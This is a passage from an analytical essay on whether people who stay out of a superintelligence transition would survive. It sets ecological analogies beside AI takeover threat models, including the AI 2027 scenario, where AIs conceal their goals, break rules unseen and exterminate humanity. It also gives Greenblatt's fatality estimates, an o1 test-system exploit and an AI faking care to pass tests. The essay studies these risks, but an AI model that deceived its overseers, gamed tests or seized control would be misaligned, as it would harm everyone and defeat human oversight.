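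Over longer periods the losses are larger but less certain. Our World in Data reports that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 85 percent over the last 100,000 years. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people have largely ignored how uncertain the early figures are, so the 85 percent is best read as a rough guide. Our World in Data also notes that humans and livestock did not simply replace wild animals ton for ton, because farming greatly increased the total weight of mammals on the planet. A superintelligence could also make the Earth far more productive, which might encourage defenders, but nearly all of the increase from farming went to humans and the animals they own.

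The closest comparison may be with other human species. About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and several others, which hunted similar animals and lived in similar places. All the others have since died out, as the model would predict for neighbors with very similar niches. This isn't proof, because researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate, disease and violence each contributed. Many people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA, which makes interbreeding an early case of some members of a weaker group joining the stronger one while the rest died out.

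Even ants do less well than their total numbers suggest. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (Liu, Sarnat and colleagues, 2025) used ant genes to trace population changes in Fiji and found that 79 percent of the species that live only there are in decline. The decline began after humans arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the past 300 years. The declining species tend to be those most sensitive to habitat disturbance, while ants that reached the islands recently are spreading. The researchers can't pinpoint the exact cause, though the evidence suggests that people are responsible, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline*. Nobody in Fiji set out to harm these ants, but human indifference was better for the species that could live in plantations and gardens than for those that needed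 undisturbed forest.

Non-participants would probably be more like the forest ants, because they can't adapt to a new environment in a few years without the technology they have refused or cannot get.

### A species can survive when most of its members don't

Defenders can still point out that humans have driven few species to extinction outright. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reports 873 extinctions since 1500 on the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List, less than 1 percent of the 105,732 species the IUCN had assessed by then. The number is certainly too low, because small and little-studied animals can die out unnoticed.

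Many more species are at risk. The Red List classed 27 percent of assessed species as threatened in 2019. By 2025 the share was 28 percent, or more than 48,600 species, according to Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct*. Estimates that include unassessed species are rougher. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that up to 1 million species faced extinction, a figure the World Economic Forum describes as based on approximations.

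Extinction is also a very late sign of decline. The total weight of marine mammals fell by about 70 percent after the 1850s, while only about 2 percent of their species died out. IUCN classes 11.5 percent of the world's bird species as threatened, but says that 61 percent have declining populations, up from 44 percent in 2016. *Circling the drain* counts slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, in about 520 years. By its figures, wild animals made up only 1 percent of the weight of the vertebrates it covers by 2015, while domestic animals made up 76 percent and humans 23 percent. These weights exclude birds and amphibians, among others.

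The meat-grinder argument is about people, but the ecological reply is mostly about species. If a Singularity killed all but 10,000 of 8 billion people, the species would survive and might recover, but 99.9999 percent of the people alive at the start would be dead. A defender who says that stronger species rarely eliminate weaker ones answers the claim that humanity would die out, but says very little about whether any particular person who stayed out would live.

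The animal figures are also biased in the other direction. Most wild animals live only a few years, so if fewer are born in each generation, a population can shrink by 70 percent in a century and a half without any animal dying earlier than it otherwise would have. When people turn a forest into a field, some animals die at once, but most of the long-term loss is animals that are never born. Non-participants who dwindled in that way over several centuries would have lost a great deal, but nobody would have killed them. A takeoff lasting only a few years would not leave time for such a gradual decline, so anyone who lost their food or sunlight would die.

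### Cows, and things more useful than cows

Cattle seem to be the best evidence that a weaker species can prosper under a stronger one. Together they weigh more than all humans, and far more of them are alive than if humans had never existed. People keep them because they turn grass into milk, meat and leather, and nobody has yet found a better way to make all three.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that people leave cows intact largely because they don't know how to turn the material in a cow into something more useful. People are already trying to grow meat in laboratories, and if they succeed, cow numbers might collapse, as horse numbers did after the car. A capable enough AI would likewise have no more use for a person once it could rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that didn't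 ask for payment. Soares accepts that people still keep some animals simply because they like them. An AI that liked having humans around would not kill them, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build one.

The argument about replacement is convincing, and it applies equally to the bees and the orchid hunters. Mutualism protects the weaker side only as long as the stronger side can't get the same service more easily another way, and a superintelligence would presumably be very good at finding easier ways. But this doesn't establish Soares's conclusion that people would die, because someone who stops being useful may just lose a job. The AI would take people apart only if their atoms, or the land and energy that keep them alive, were worth more to it than the effort of taking them.

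Cows, the most successful animal in the table, are also a bad example for defenders to rely on. Beef cattle can live for 15 years or more, but most farms in rich countries slaughter them before they are three. The species flourishes because farmers breed replacements. A superintelligence that treated people the same way would keep humanity going while killing nearly every human.

Soares has a separate answer for animals that nobody farms, such as ants, which people leave alone partly because collecting them would take more effort than they are worth. On his view, an indifferent AI could use both the Sun's energy and the energy in living things on the Earth, so it would have reason to collect the living things if they held more energy than collecting them took, however much the Sun held. He recalls, without having checked it for years, that burning all the living things on a square meter yields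 about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area.

The figure is roughly right. All life on Earth contains roughly 2 × 10²² joules, nearly all of it in land plants, which equals about eight days of sunlight on the land (original calculations). That is about 30 years of humanity's present energy use, so an early superintelligence that was short of power might want it. A complete Dyson swarm would collect the same amount in about 50 millionths of a second. An AI with such a swarm would hardly find it worth building machines to gather forests and people for fuel, even if it cared about neither. People would then have much less reason to worry about the AI burning them than about it taking the land and sunlight they need.

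### What ants would not think to ask for

All these comparisons assume that the stronger side doesn't care about the weaker one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what would happen if it did. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans. He asks whether ants could give instructions that turned out well for them when they can't imagine most of what humans can do. He sets aside whether anyone could make humans serve ants in the first place.

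In the first memoir, the humans do the jobs an ant would think of. They build bridges for the colony and kill anteaters with spears. They never study disease, because no ant would ask them to, and when a plague kills the colonies, the humans have no idea what to do. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the colonies to spear them. Some ants get eaten. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because ants have no concept of a farm.

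The next three memoirs restrict the humans in different ways to prevent such surprises, and in each a fungus kills many ants. In one, the humans may study whatever they like but may act only in the old ways. In another, they may only give the ants information, but no one can explain infection to an ant. In the third, they may take only actions that an ant would recognize, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal.

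The ants fare better in the last two memoirs. In the sixth, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may alter it, but the humans may do anything elsewhere. They fill other planets with laboratories whose only purpose is to keep the ants on Earth safe from disease, volcanoes and meteorites. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand, and sends some of the ants off in spaceships at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that understood spaceships would no longer be much like an ant.

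Conitzer shows that none of these arrangements is fully satisfactory, but non-participants who only want to stay alive could accept an imperfect one. In four of the first five memoirs, the ants die of a natural disease that their helpers fail to stop. Only the anteater farms involve people killing ants through their own projects. Conitzer criticizes the sacred ant hill partly because it would keep ants from ever spreading to other planets, but it would suit most people who had chosen to stay human on Earth.

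Protecting ants would work only if the protection covered everything they needed. An ant might ask humans to keep away from its hill, but it would not think to mention pesticides, groundwater or the climate. People could make the same kind of mistake when drawing up terms for non-participants. They would certainly ask for air, farmland and sunlight, but might easily forget the waste heat from a swarm of solar collectors. The larger danger is from threats that no human has thought of, because the terms could not list them.

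Unlike ants, people can describe the result they want even when they can't foresee the threats. Doctors know fairly precisely how much heat, air, food and water a human body needs, whereas ants don't know what temperature kills them. People could ask a superintelligence to keep those conditions within safe limits, whatever else it did, and to explain any plan that might affect them. Conitzer takes seriously the possibility that language and culture let people go on learning without limit, in which case no plan would be completely beyond them. He isn't confident of this, and points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century.

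## A takeover: people killed as rivals or obstacles

Humans can ignore ants partly because no ant colony could ever build something that threatens them. People who had just built a superintelligence would be harder to ignore, because they might build another one. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives this as a separate reason for an AI to kill everyone, and it would apply even to an AI that wanted nothing people own. The argument has roughly four steps:

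1. People who have built one superintelligence could build another.
2. The second could get in the first one's way, even if people alone could not.
3. The first therefore has a reason to prevent the second, almost whatever its goals are.
4. Killing people is the easiest way to do that.

Even a superintelligence with a modest goal, running on a power source that no human wants, could lose everything to a rival with more ambitious goals. Such a rival would be far more dangerous than the lunatic's bomb that worried Sandberg in 1998, and by building the first superintelligence, humans would have shown that they could build another.

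Whether people could build another AI depends on what equipment they have left. Today's most capable AI systems need large data centers full of chips that only a handful of factories can make. A late rival would also start far behind. If the first AI expanded as fast as Armstrong and Sandberg's machines on Mercury, almost 700-fold every five years, it would be nearly half a million times the size of a rival that began the same process ten years later (original calculation). The rival might still do some damage, or have a better design.

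The first AI might not need to fight a rival. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 about a race between an American and a Chinese AI company. In both of its endings, the two sides' superintelligences bargain instead of going to war. But each has to give something up, so an AI would still prefer to have no rival.

### Disarming people or killing them

The last step is the weakest. Soares thinks that taking people apart sounds "much easier" than monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt to build a rival, even while they try to subvert the monitoring. But he considers only those two options. An AI could instead take over the data centers and chip factories. It would then mostly have to watch for new ones, which are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power.

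In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, two superintelligences enforce their treaty by having both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only a treaty-abiding AI. They don't need to find every old chip, because once most of the hardware on each side is running the new system, anyone who wanted to attack the other country would have to win a civil war first. A single AI could use the same method to keep people from building a competitor, without having to kill anyone.

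Watching everyone individually would at first take a large share of the available power. At 1 kilowatt of computing per person, roughly what one large AI chip uses today, watching 8 billion people would take 8 terawatts, or about two fifths of humanity's present energy use. An AI with a complete Dyson swarm would need only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its power to do the same (original calculations). Soares's comparison is therefore most convincing early on. But an attack would also be most dangerous for the AI then, because it would still depend on people to run its power stations and mines, and they could still switch it off.

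A simple model shows how the balance changes. Let p be the AI's chance of keeping control if it disarms people, and q its chance if it kills them. Let c be the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value it places on being in control. Disarming them is the better choice if

p(1 + c) > q

If mass killing would provoke so much resistance that it lowered an AI's chance of keeping control, even an AI with no concern for people would leave them alive. But if killing everyone would raise that chance from 99 percent to 99.1 percent, the AI would spare people only if its concern for them, c, was more than about one thousandth. A c of about one billionth might persuade it to delay its industry to protect people from the heat, but that is about a million times too small to save them in this struggle for control.

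Once the AI's power is overwhelming, it is almost certain to succeed whether or not it kills people, so killing them gains it almost nothing. The most dangerous period is probably after the AI stops needing human workers but before it is safe from human weapons or a human-built rival.

### The "Race" ending of *AI 2027*

In the scenario's darker ending, "Race", the American company's system, Agent-5, could plausibly attempt a coup by December 2027. It holds back because people could probably still shut it down. Instead, it gains influence as a trusted adviser to senior officials and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. By the end of 2028, the new robot factories in America and China produce a million robots a month.

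In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them. It inherits their goals of doing research and gaining knowledge and influence, with almost no regard for what humans want, but people believe its goal is for America and China to flourish. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before acting, because more power makes success more certain. Meanwhile, people enjoy a luxurious basic income and cures for most diseases, and their trust grows with every week that nothing bad happens.

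By early 2030, the robot economy has filled its special zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months it expands around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment" and kills nearly all of them within hours. Drones kill the few survivors. By 2035, data centers, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth's surface, and rings of satellites orbit the Sun.

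Some traces of humanity remain. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for future study or revival, alongside animal and plant genomes. Bioengineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like settings and excitedly approve of everything the AI does.

Consensus-1 kills these people as obstacles rather than rivals, because it wants the land they live on. It already controls the main computing hardware, the governments and the media, and everyone knows that humans would lose a fight. It has also dealt with the danger of a human-built rival without killing anyone. Nor are resources scarce. Even 10 trillion tons of material in orbit would equal only about 4 millionths of the asteroid belt's mass (original calculation). Leaving people their cities while it expanded into space would presumably have slowed the AI only a little.

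In the other ending, the Chinese superintelligence has much the same attitude and considers the Chinese population an "annoying impediment". But the American one is stronger and has been successfully trained to do what its makers want. The Chinese AI settles for a share of the resources in space and lets the American side do as it likes on Earth. So people can survive an AI that doesn't care about them if a stronger one protects them.

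### Estimates of how many would die

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that go badly against their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He expects about half of all living people to die in that case and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. These figures are judgments, since nobody has ever observed an AI takeover, and he calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. He leaves out cases where digital posthumans hold much of the power, so the figures don't cover a Singularity in which upgraded humans do the killing.

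| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8 percent | 4 percent | Not given |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | Not given | 5 percent | 25 percent |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt thinks that about 35 percent of people die on average, which accounts for the rest of the expected deaths.

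He thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. His figure for this risk isn't higher because protecting people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and he sees around a 70 percent chance that the AIs would have some small motive to protect them and that it would be enough. An AI could also come to want people dead through training, where humans are so prominent that it might develop strange preferences about them. He considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

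Greenblatt is least certain about the takeover itself, which he says could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, since it would be less confident of winning any other way. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and if there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass deaths. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while. He agrees that a tiny motive to keep people alive would prevent few of these deaths. His 25 percent comes to about 2 billion of the 8 billion people now alive, not counting anyone killed by industry.

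He counts people as dead if the AI scans their brains without their consent and they would object on reflection, or if nobody ever runs the copies. By that standard, the stored victims in *AI 2027* are dead unless someone revives them.

Greenblatt's figure is fairly moderate partly because human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that coup leaders want subjects and that a massacre can bring sanctions, whereas an AI needs neither subjects nor trade with humans. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth also need very few of their citizens. He added that killing people early would only increase the risk for an AI that could build up power gradually, as the one in *AI 2027* does. The commenters seem right that an AI has no use for subjects, but it would still have reason to fear provoking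 a response.

One of them also argued that an AI could comfortably leave humanity alone only if it had pulled very far ahead very fast. If so, a slow takeoff would give non-participants more time, but it could also lengthen the period in which the AI is strong enough to kill people and still has reason to fear them.

Greenblatt later raised his estimates in the comments, to about a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion kills most people and about a 25 percent chance of something like extinction. Other readers were more pessimistic, and one gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care about people even a little. Another doubted that anyone knows enough to estimate these probabilities.

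In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argues that a takeover would kill either few people or nearly everyone. He doesn't expect people to passively let industry kill them. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight desperately, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a motive to exterminate them. He argues that societies can limit the damage from a disaster until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Killing about half of humanity would take a very particular combination of ability and intention. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would coolly weigh human lives against distant galaxies, because today's systems often seem irrational or deliberately malicious when they defy people.

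He estimates a 29 percent chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 percent of people to die.

Levin doesn't show how he arrived at 89 percent. He would get that figure if takeovers were the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die, and if the middle group lost half its people on average. But that definition excludes bloodless takeovers, and how common those would be is a large part of his disagreement with Greenblatt. If bloodless takeovers made up 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points, the expected share of people who die in a takeover would fall to about 70 percent (original calculations).

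His point about resistance is more convincing. Greenblatt lists industry and the takeover as separate causes of death, but industry could lead to killings in a takeover, because an AI that at first wanted only land for its factories could make enemies of everyone the factories endangered. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because an AI, unlike a crashing plane, could choose how many people to kill. If it were strong enough to exterminate people, it would usually also be strong enough to stop once it had disarmed them.

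Greenblatt's figures also apply only if the AI wins. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If one did, extinction would be a serious possibility but not the default on Greenblatt's original estimate, and close to the default on Levin's, though neither of them thinks it would be certain.

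### Who would count as a rival

Joining the Singularity would not protect anyone from an AI that was guarding against rivals. Enhanced people would be a greater threat to it than farmers who had refused every upgrade, because they could build a competitor sooner. Even if the AI only disarmed its potential rivals, those who had joined could fare worse. Shutting down every computer outside its control would stop all the uploads, which need data centers to run, but leave the farmers alive. Staying out might therefore be safer in a struggle for control. More resources would not remove the danger to either group, because a rival could still emerge in a solar system with ten times as much matter and sunlight.

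## Sparing people out of slight concern or for trade

Even an AI with nothing to fear from rivals would need a reason to leave people alive, such as a little concern for them or something to gain from them. With good engineering, leaving the Earth its daylight would take only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Defenders of the Singularity often treat this small fraction as an answer in itself, but it doesn't give a superintelligence a motive to forgo even that much sunlight.

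### Arnault's $77

In 2024, Yudkowsky attacked the argument that a powerful AI would spare humans because it would give up so little by doing so. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion. If you take the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18, and he won't send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random things at $77 each, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* makes the same point with a pile of 41 stones, which almost anybody could keep in the house but almost nobody does.

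Critics answered that billionaires do pay for things like this. Arnault has given large sums to charity, and Jeff Bezos paid to raise Apollo 11's engines from the sea floor. Arnault also has a reason to refuse a stranger who asks for $77, because giving that much to everyone in the world would cost about $620 billion, more than three times what he has. That reason would not apply to humanity, which would be asking only once, on behalf of all its members, and for something it already had. One critic compared humanity to a founder whose company earned $77 a year until Arnault took it over, and who now asks Arnault to keep paying him that amount so that he doesn't starve.

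These are fair objections to the example. A rich man who heard that $77 would save a harmless species from extinction would very probably pay. But he would pay because he cared a little about the species, or about his reputation among people who did. The critics still have to show that a superintelligence would have a similar motive. Yudkowsky was arguing only that the size of the solar system doesn't give an AI a motive to spare people. He added that an AI with that motive would hardly need a large solar system, because it could keep people alive on a fraction of the Earth's sunlight.

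An AI that gave us a planet might also have equally good reasons to give one to other species, or to the earlier generations of AI that led to it. A budget of one millionth of the Sun's output would cover about 2,200 claims as large as the sunlight that reaches Earth (original calculation), so these rival claims would matter only if thousands of them came before ours or the budget was much smaller.

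### How much concern would be enough

Suppose an AI values its resources in direct proportion to their quantity, and also gives some weight w to human survival. It tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

R + wH

Here R is the share of all resources that it keeps for its own projects, and H is 1 if humans survive and 0 if they don't. If sparing people costs a share c, the AI gets 1 − c + w by sparing them and 1 by not sparing them. It therefore spares them only if

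w > c

If c is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, an AI with a w of one billionth gains a net 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ by leaving the Earth lit, so it does. An AI with a w of one ten-billionth would lose 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ by doing the same, so it takes the light. An AI with a w of zero would darken the Earth to gain even a single watt, so lowering c through better engineering would not change its decision.

Sparing humans might also delay the AI. By Ord's figures, the part of the universe that it could reach shrinks by one part in 5 billion each year. The table shows the most power that an AI would give up, or the longest delay it would accept, for humans to survive (original calculations).

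| Weight on human survival | Power it would give up, if it had a complete Dyson swarm | Delay it would accept, if it wanted the whole reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 380 terawatts, about 20 times what humanity uses today | 2 days |
| One billionth | About twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5 years |
| One millionth | About 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 5,000 years |

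An AI that gave people a weight of one trillionth would supply the roughly 80 terawatts needed to keep them in sealed habitats, but it would not give up the energy needed for daylight on the Earth. It would also refuse to delay its industry by a month to protect people, which is the upper end of Greenblatt's estimate of the delay required. An AI that gave people a weight of one billionth would accept a delay about 60 times as long. The difference between a trillionth and a billionth could therefore determine whether people on the Earth live.

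The rule is easier to meet if each additional resource adds less to the AI's satisfaction. If the last tenth of its resources added only a thousandth of its total satisfaction, giving up the Earth's light would lower that satisfaction by 100 times less, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹² in the same units. An AI that was completely satisfied with a few gigawatts would have no use for the light.

Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will stay so easygoing. He says that if a company built an AI that went off to live in the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also points to a 2024 test of the hacking skills of OpenAI's o1 model. The target program was broken, so o1 found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to restart the program with a command that printed the answer. This shows persistence, but a persistent AI could still stop when it finished its task,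 so it doesn't show a desire for unlimited resources. The commercial argument is better, because firms will keep paying for systems that solve harder problems. Yudkowsky adds that a goal with a hundred parts probably has at least one that more energy would always serve. If he is right, c stays above zero, and a defender needs to show that w does too.

### Why an AI might care a little

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that it probably would be. In the discussion under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he used "kindness" to mean caring at least slightly about whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this. That seems right, since a millionth of the world's yearly output is a little over $100 million, and several animal charities each raise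 more than that. Humans also kill enormous numbers of animals, but Christiano argues that they do it for some meaningful benefit and would not do it for an arbitrarily small one.

Humans are the only example anyone has of a highly intelligent species, and they pass the test easily. Christiano therefore found it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind. He expected a messy process to produce minds with many different preferences, making it more likely that at least one preference would be kind. Neither evolution nor training puts much pressure on a mind to lose such a small preference. Developers also train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well, which seems at least as likely to produce some kindness as anything in human evolution.

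Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents that an AI would not share. Our ancestors needed to trade favors, usually lived near relatives and allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replied that a list of about ten separate causes suggests that kindness arises easily, because other minds would have accidents of their own. This is a good reply to anyone who puts the chance of a slightly kind AI near zero. But the causes may not be separate. Favors, relatives and empathy all mattered because people lived in small groups of rough equals, and an AI might never live in a similar group.

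Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* discusses another possible cause of kindness, which is that people can often detect those who only pretend to care, so it helps to care in a way that others can check. Developers test their AI systems too, but a system could pass either by caring about people or by getting better at pretending. Soares believes that making an AI truly nice is about as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. Christiano concedes that training could remove kindness if it continued long enough in situations where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

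Other commenters thought that an AI might lose its kindness after careful reflection, because it might see no reason to favor existing people over better ones it could create. One reader who loathed factory farming, and would spend much of his own money to end it, said he would not mind a future with no chickens. Christiano doubted that reflection would remove even 99 percent of humans' kindness to existing creatures. An AI that started with a weight of one millionth on kindness and lost 99 percent of it would still have more than 20 times the weight needed for it to leave the Earth its daylight (original calculation). Reflection would be much worse for people if it replaced the concern with a different one.

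### Caring about something slightly different

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this problem in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think an AI is unlikely to pick up a preference just because the idea appears in its training data. Even if an AI picked up millions of preferences, including one for free people getting what they want, they expect the other preferences to distort that one. Just as humans who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them.

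Suppose the AI puts a weight w on existing humans and a weight v on an edited version of them that would need the same resources. If it has to choose between them, it keeps the existing humans only if w is greater than both v and c, the value it puts on the sunlight they use. With a w of one millionth and a v of two millionths, it would value us about 2,200 times more than our sunlight and still replace us. Needing little sunlight doesn't help us in this case, because the edited version would need just as little.

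A superintelligence is more likely to spare existing humans if it can also have the kind of humans it prefers. It could leave the existing humans on Earth and make its preferred kind on another planet. The danger is greatest if it wants the people who already exist to be different, as a doctor wants a patient to be well, because a second population elsewhere would not satisfy it. Soares raised the idea of making two copies of a weaker species and treating them differently, but he was skeptical that anyone would do it.

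Christiano thinks ordinary kindness is less likely to go wrong in this way. Most people who want to help a creature will try something else if it strongly objects, and he thinks one can avoid murdering humans without solving deep problems about what they would ideally want. Another commenter suggested that an AI worried about ruining people's lives could leave them alone. Soares still doubted that AIs would respect people's wishes in an intuitively reasonable way, but he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive but warp them.

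The essay on the book's website gives examples of how a little concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might build people a small world and satisfy their cruel wishes along with their kind ones, or govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. It might count all living things nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might move everyone into a computer, where the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares say these are illustrations and that they don't really expect the future to take any such path.

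They are asking whether the future would be wonderful, though, not whether people who stay out would live. A world stuck with the values of the 2020s would frustrate many people, but those who stayed out would still be alive, as they would be in the small world with its cruel wishes. The careless wish would kill everyone, the nematode paradise might well do so, and the computer would leave no ordinary humans. So even if slight concern nearly always produced a bad result, many of the bad results would be counterexamples to the meat grinder.

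Some ways of being spared could be worse than dying. The cryptographer Wei Dai asked why an AI that gave a trillionth of its weight to protecting weak agents would not give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or its power over others. He thought he might prefer an AI that killed everyone. Christiano replied that he had set such preferences aside from the start. He said he was arguing only against the claim that an AI would care so little about people either way that it would use them for their atoms. His argument can support a w above zero without showing that people should welcome the result.

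### When taking is cheaper than buying

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if it gained from dealing with them. Let g be that gain, as a share of everything it has. The rule then becomes

w + g > c

Those who expect trade to protect people often rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The economist David Ricardo made the principle famous in the early nineteenth century. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

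| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make everything alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but its advantage is larger in making buns. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania can make 45 hot dogs and swap 15 of them for 30 buns. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour while Sylvania saves five.

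The arithmetic is correct, but Ricardo's result only compares trading with being on one's own, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* emphasizes. *Comparative advantage and AI* adds that the theorem assumes each side can choose to be left alone, and doesn't rule out that one side could gain more by killing the other and taking its property. In the symbols above, comparative advantage shows that g is at least zero, but if w is zero, people need g to be greater than c. The theorem also doesn't determine who gets most of the benefit, as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out.

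Trade alone would save the Earth's daylight only if people produced more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with the same light. The Earth receives about 21 megawatts of sunlight per person. If a swarm turned a third of that into electricity, it could run about 7,000 of today's large AI chips at 1 kilowatt each, so each person, on average, would have to be worth more to the AI than those 7,000 chips. In a sealed habitat that used 10 kilowatts per person, each would have to be worth more than 10 chips (original calculations). *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and the comparison with 7,000 chips strongly supports that claim.

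Yudkowsky's examples are the Native Americans, whose land was worth more to Europeans than their labor, and horses after the arrival of the car. A reader of *Comparative advantage and AI* objected strongly to the idea that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. Colonists did buy furs and food from them, often for generations, but also took most of their land. This history suggests that trade can last a long time without protecting the weaker side.

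Taking things by force also uses resources, and an AI that could get rich lawfully might have little reason to fight a war. But a war requires fewer of its resources as the AI gains power. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. If so, people would have almost nothing to threaten a superintelligence with. *Comparative advantage and AI* observes that someone with no leverage might be offered nothing better than a painless death in return for not fighting back.

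People could try to make deals while an AI still needed their help. It might promise to leave the Earth alone in exchange for hardware or freedom. But people would have lost the power to enforce the promise by the time the AI had to keep it, so they would need some way to tell in advance whether the AI would keep its word.

### What ants could sell

"We don't trade with ants" is a common reply to people who expect a superintelligence to trade with us. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, concludes that most people misunderstand the comparison by assuming that ants have nothing we want, or that we could take it if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, carry glue into cracks, watch for smoke inside walls and drive other insects off crops. Farmers have used them against pests since about 400 AD. People can't get most of this work by force, because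 killing the ants wouldn't get it done.

Grace estimates a wage for ants that clean floors. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 as sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, whereas light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

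Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. If we could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for leaving, both sides would gain. Ants may also be unable to remember a bargain for five minutes. AI systems can already talk to people, and people could make a deal with an AI without understanding all of its ideas.

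She is right that power alone doesn't end trade, which gives people some hope while AIs are powerful but still can't do everything. But she points out that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, whereas ants can do things humans can't. She says we would then be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. One service people could still offer is leaving land an AI wanted. The AI might pay them to go if moving them took fewer resources than fighting them, which is more likely if they would fight desperately, as Levin predicts. The payment would have to include somewhere to live, because ants that leave a kitchen still have the garden, but people who left the Earth would need the AI to build them a habitat and keep it running.

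### Buyers beyond the Earth

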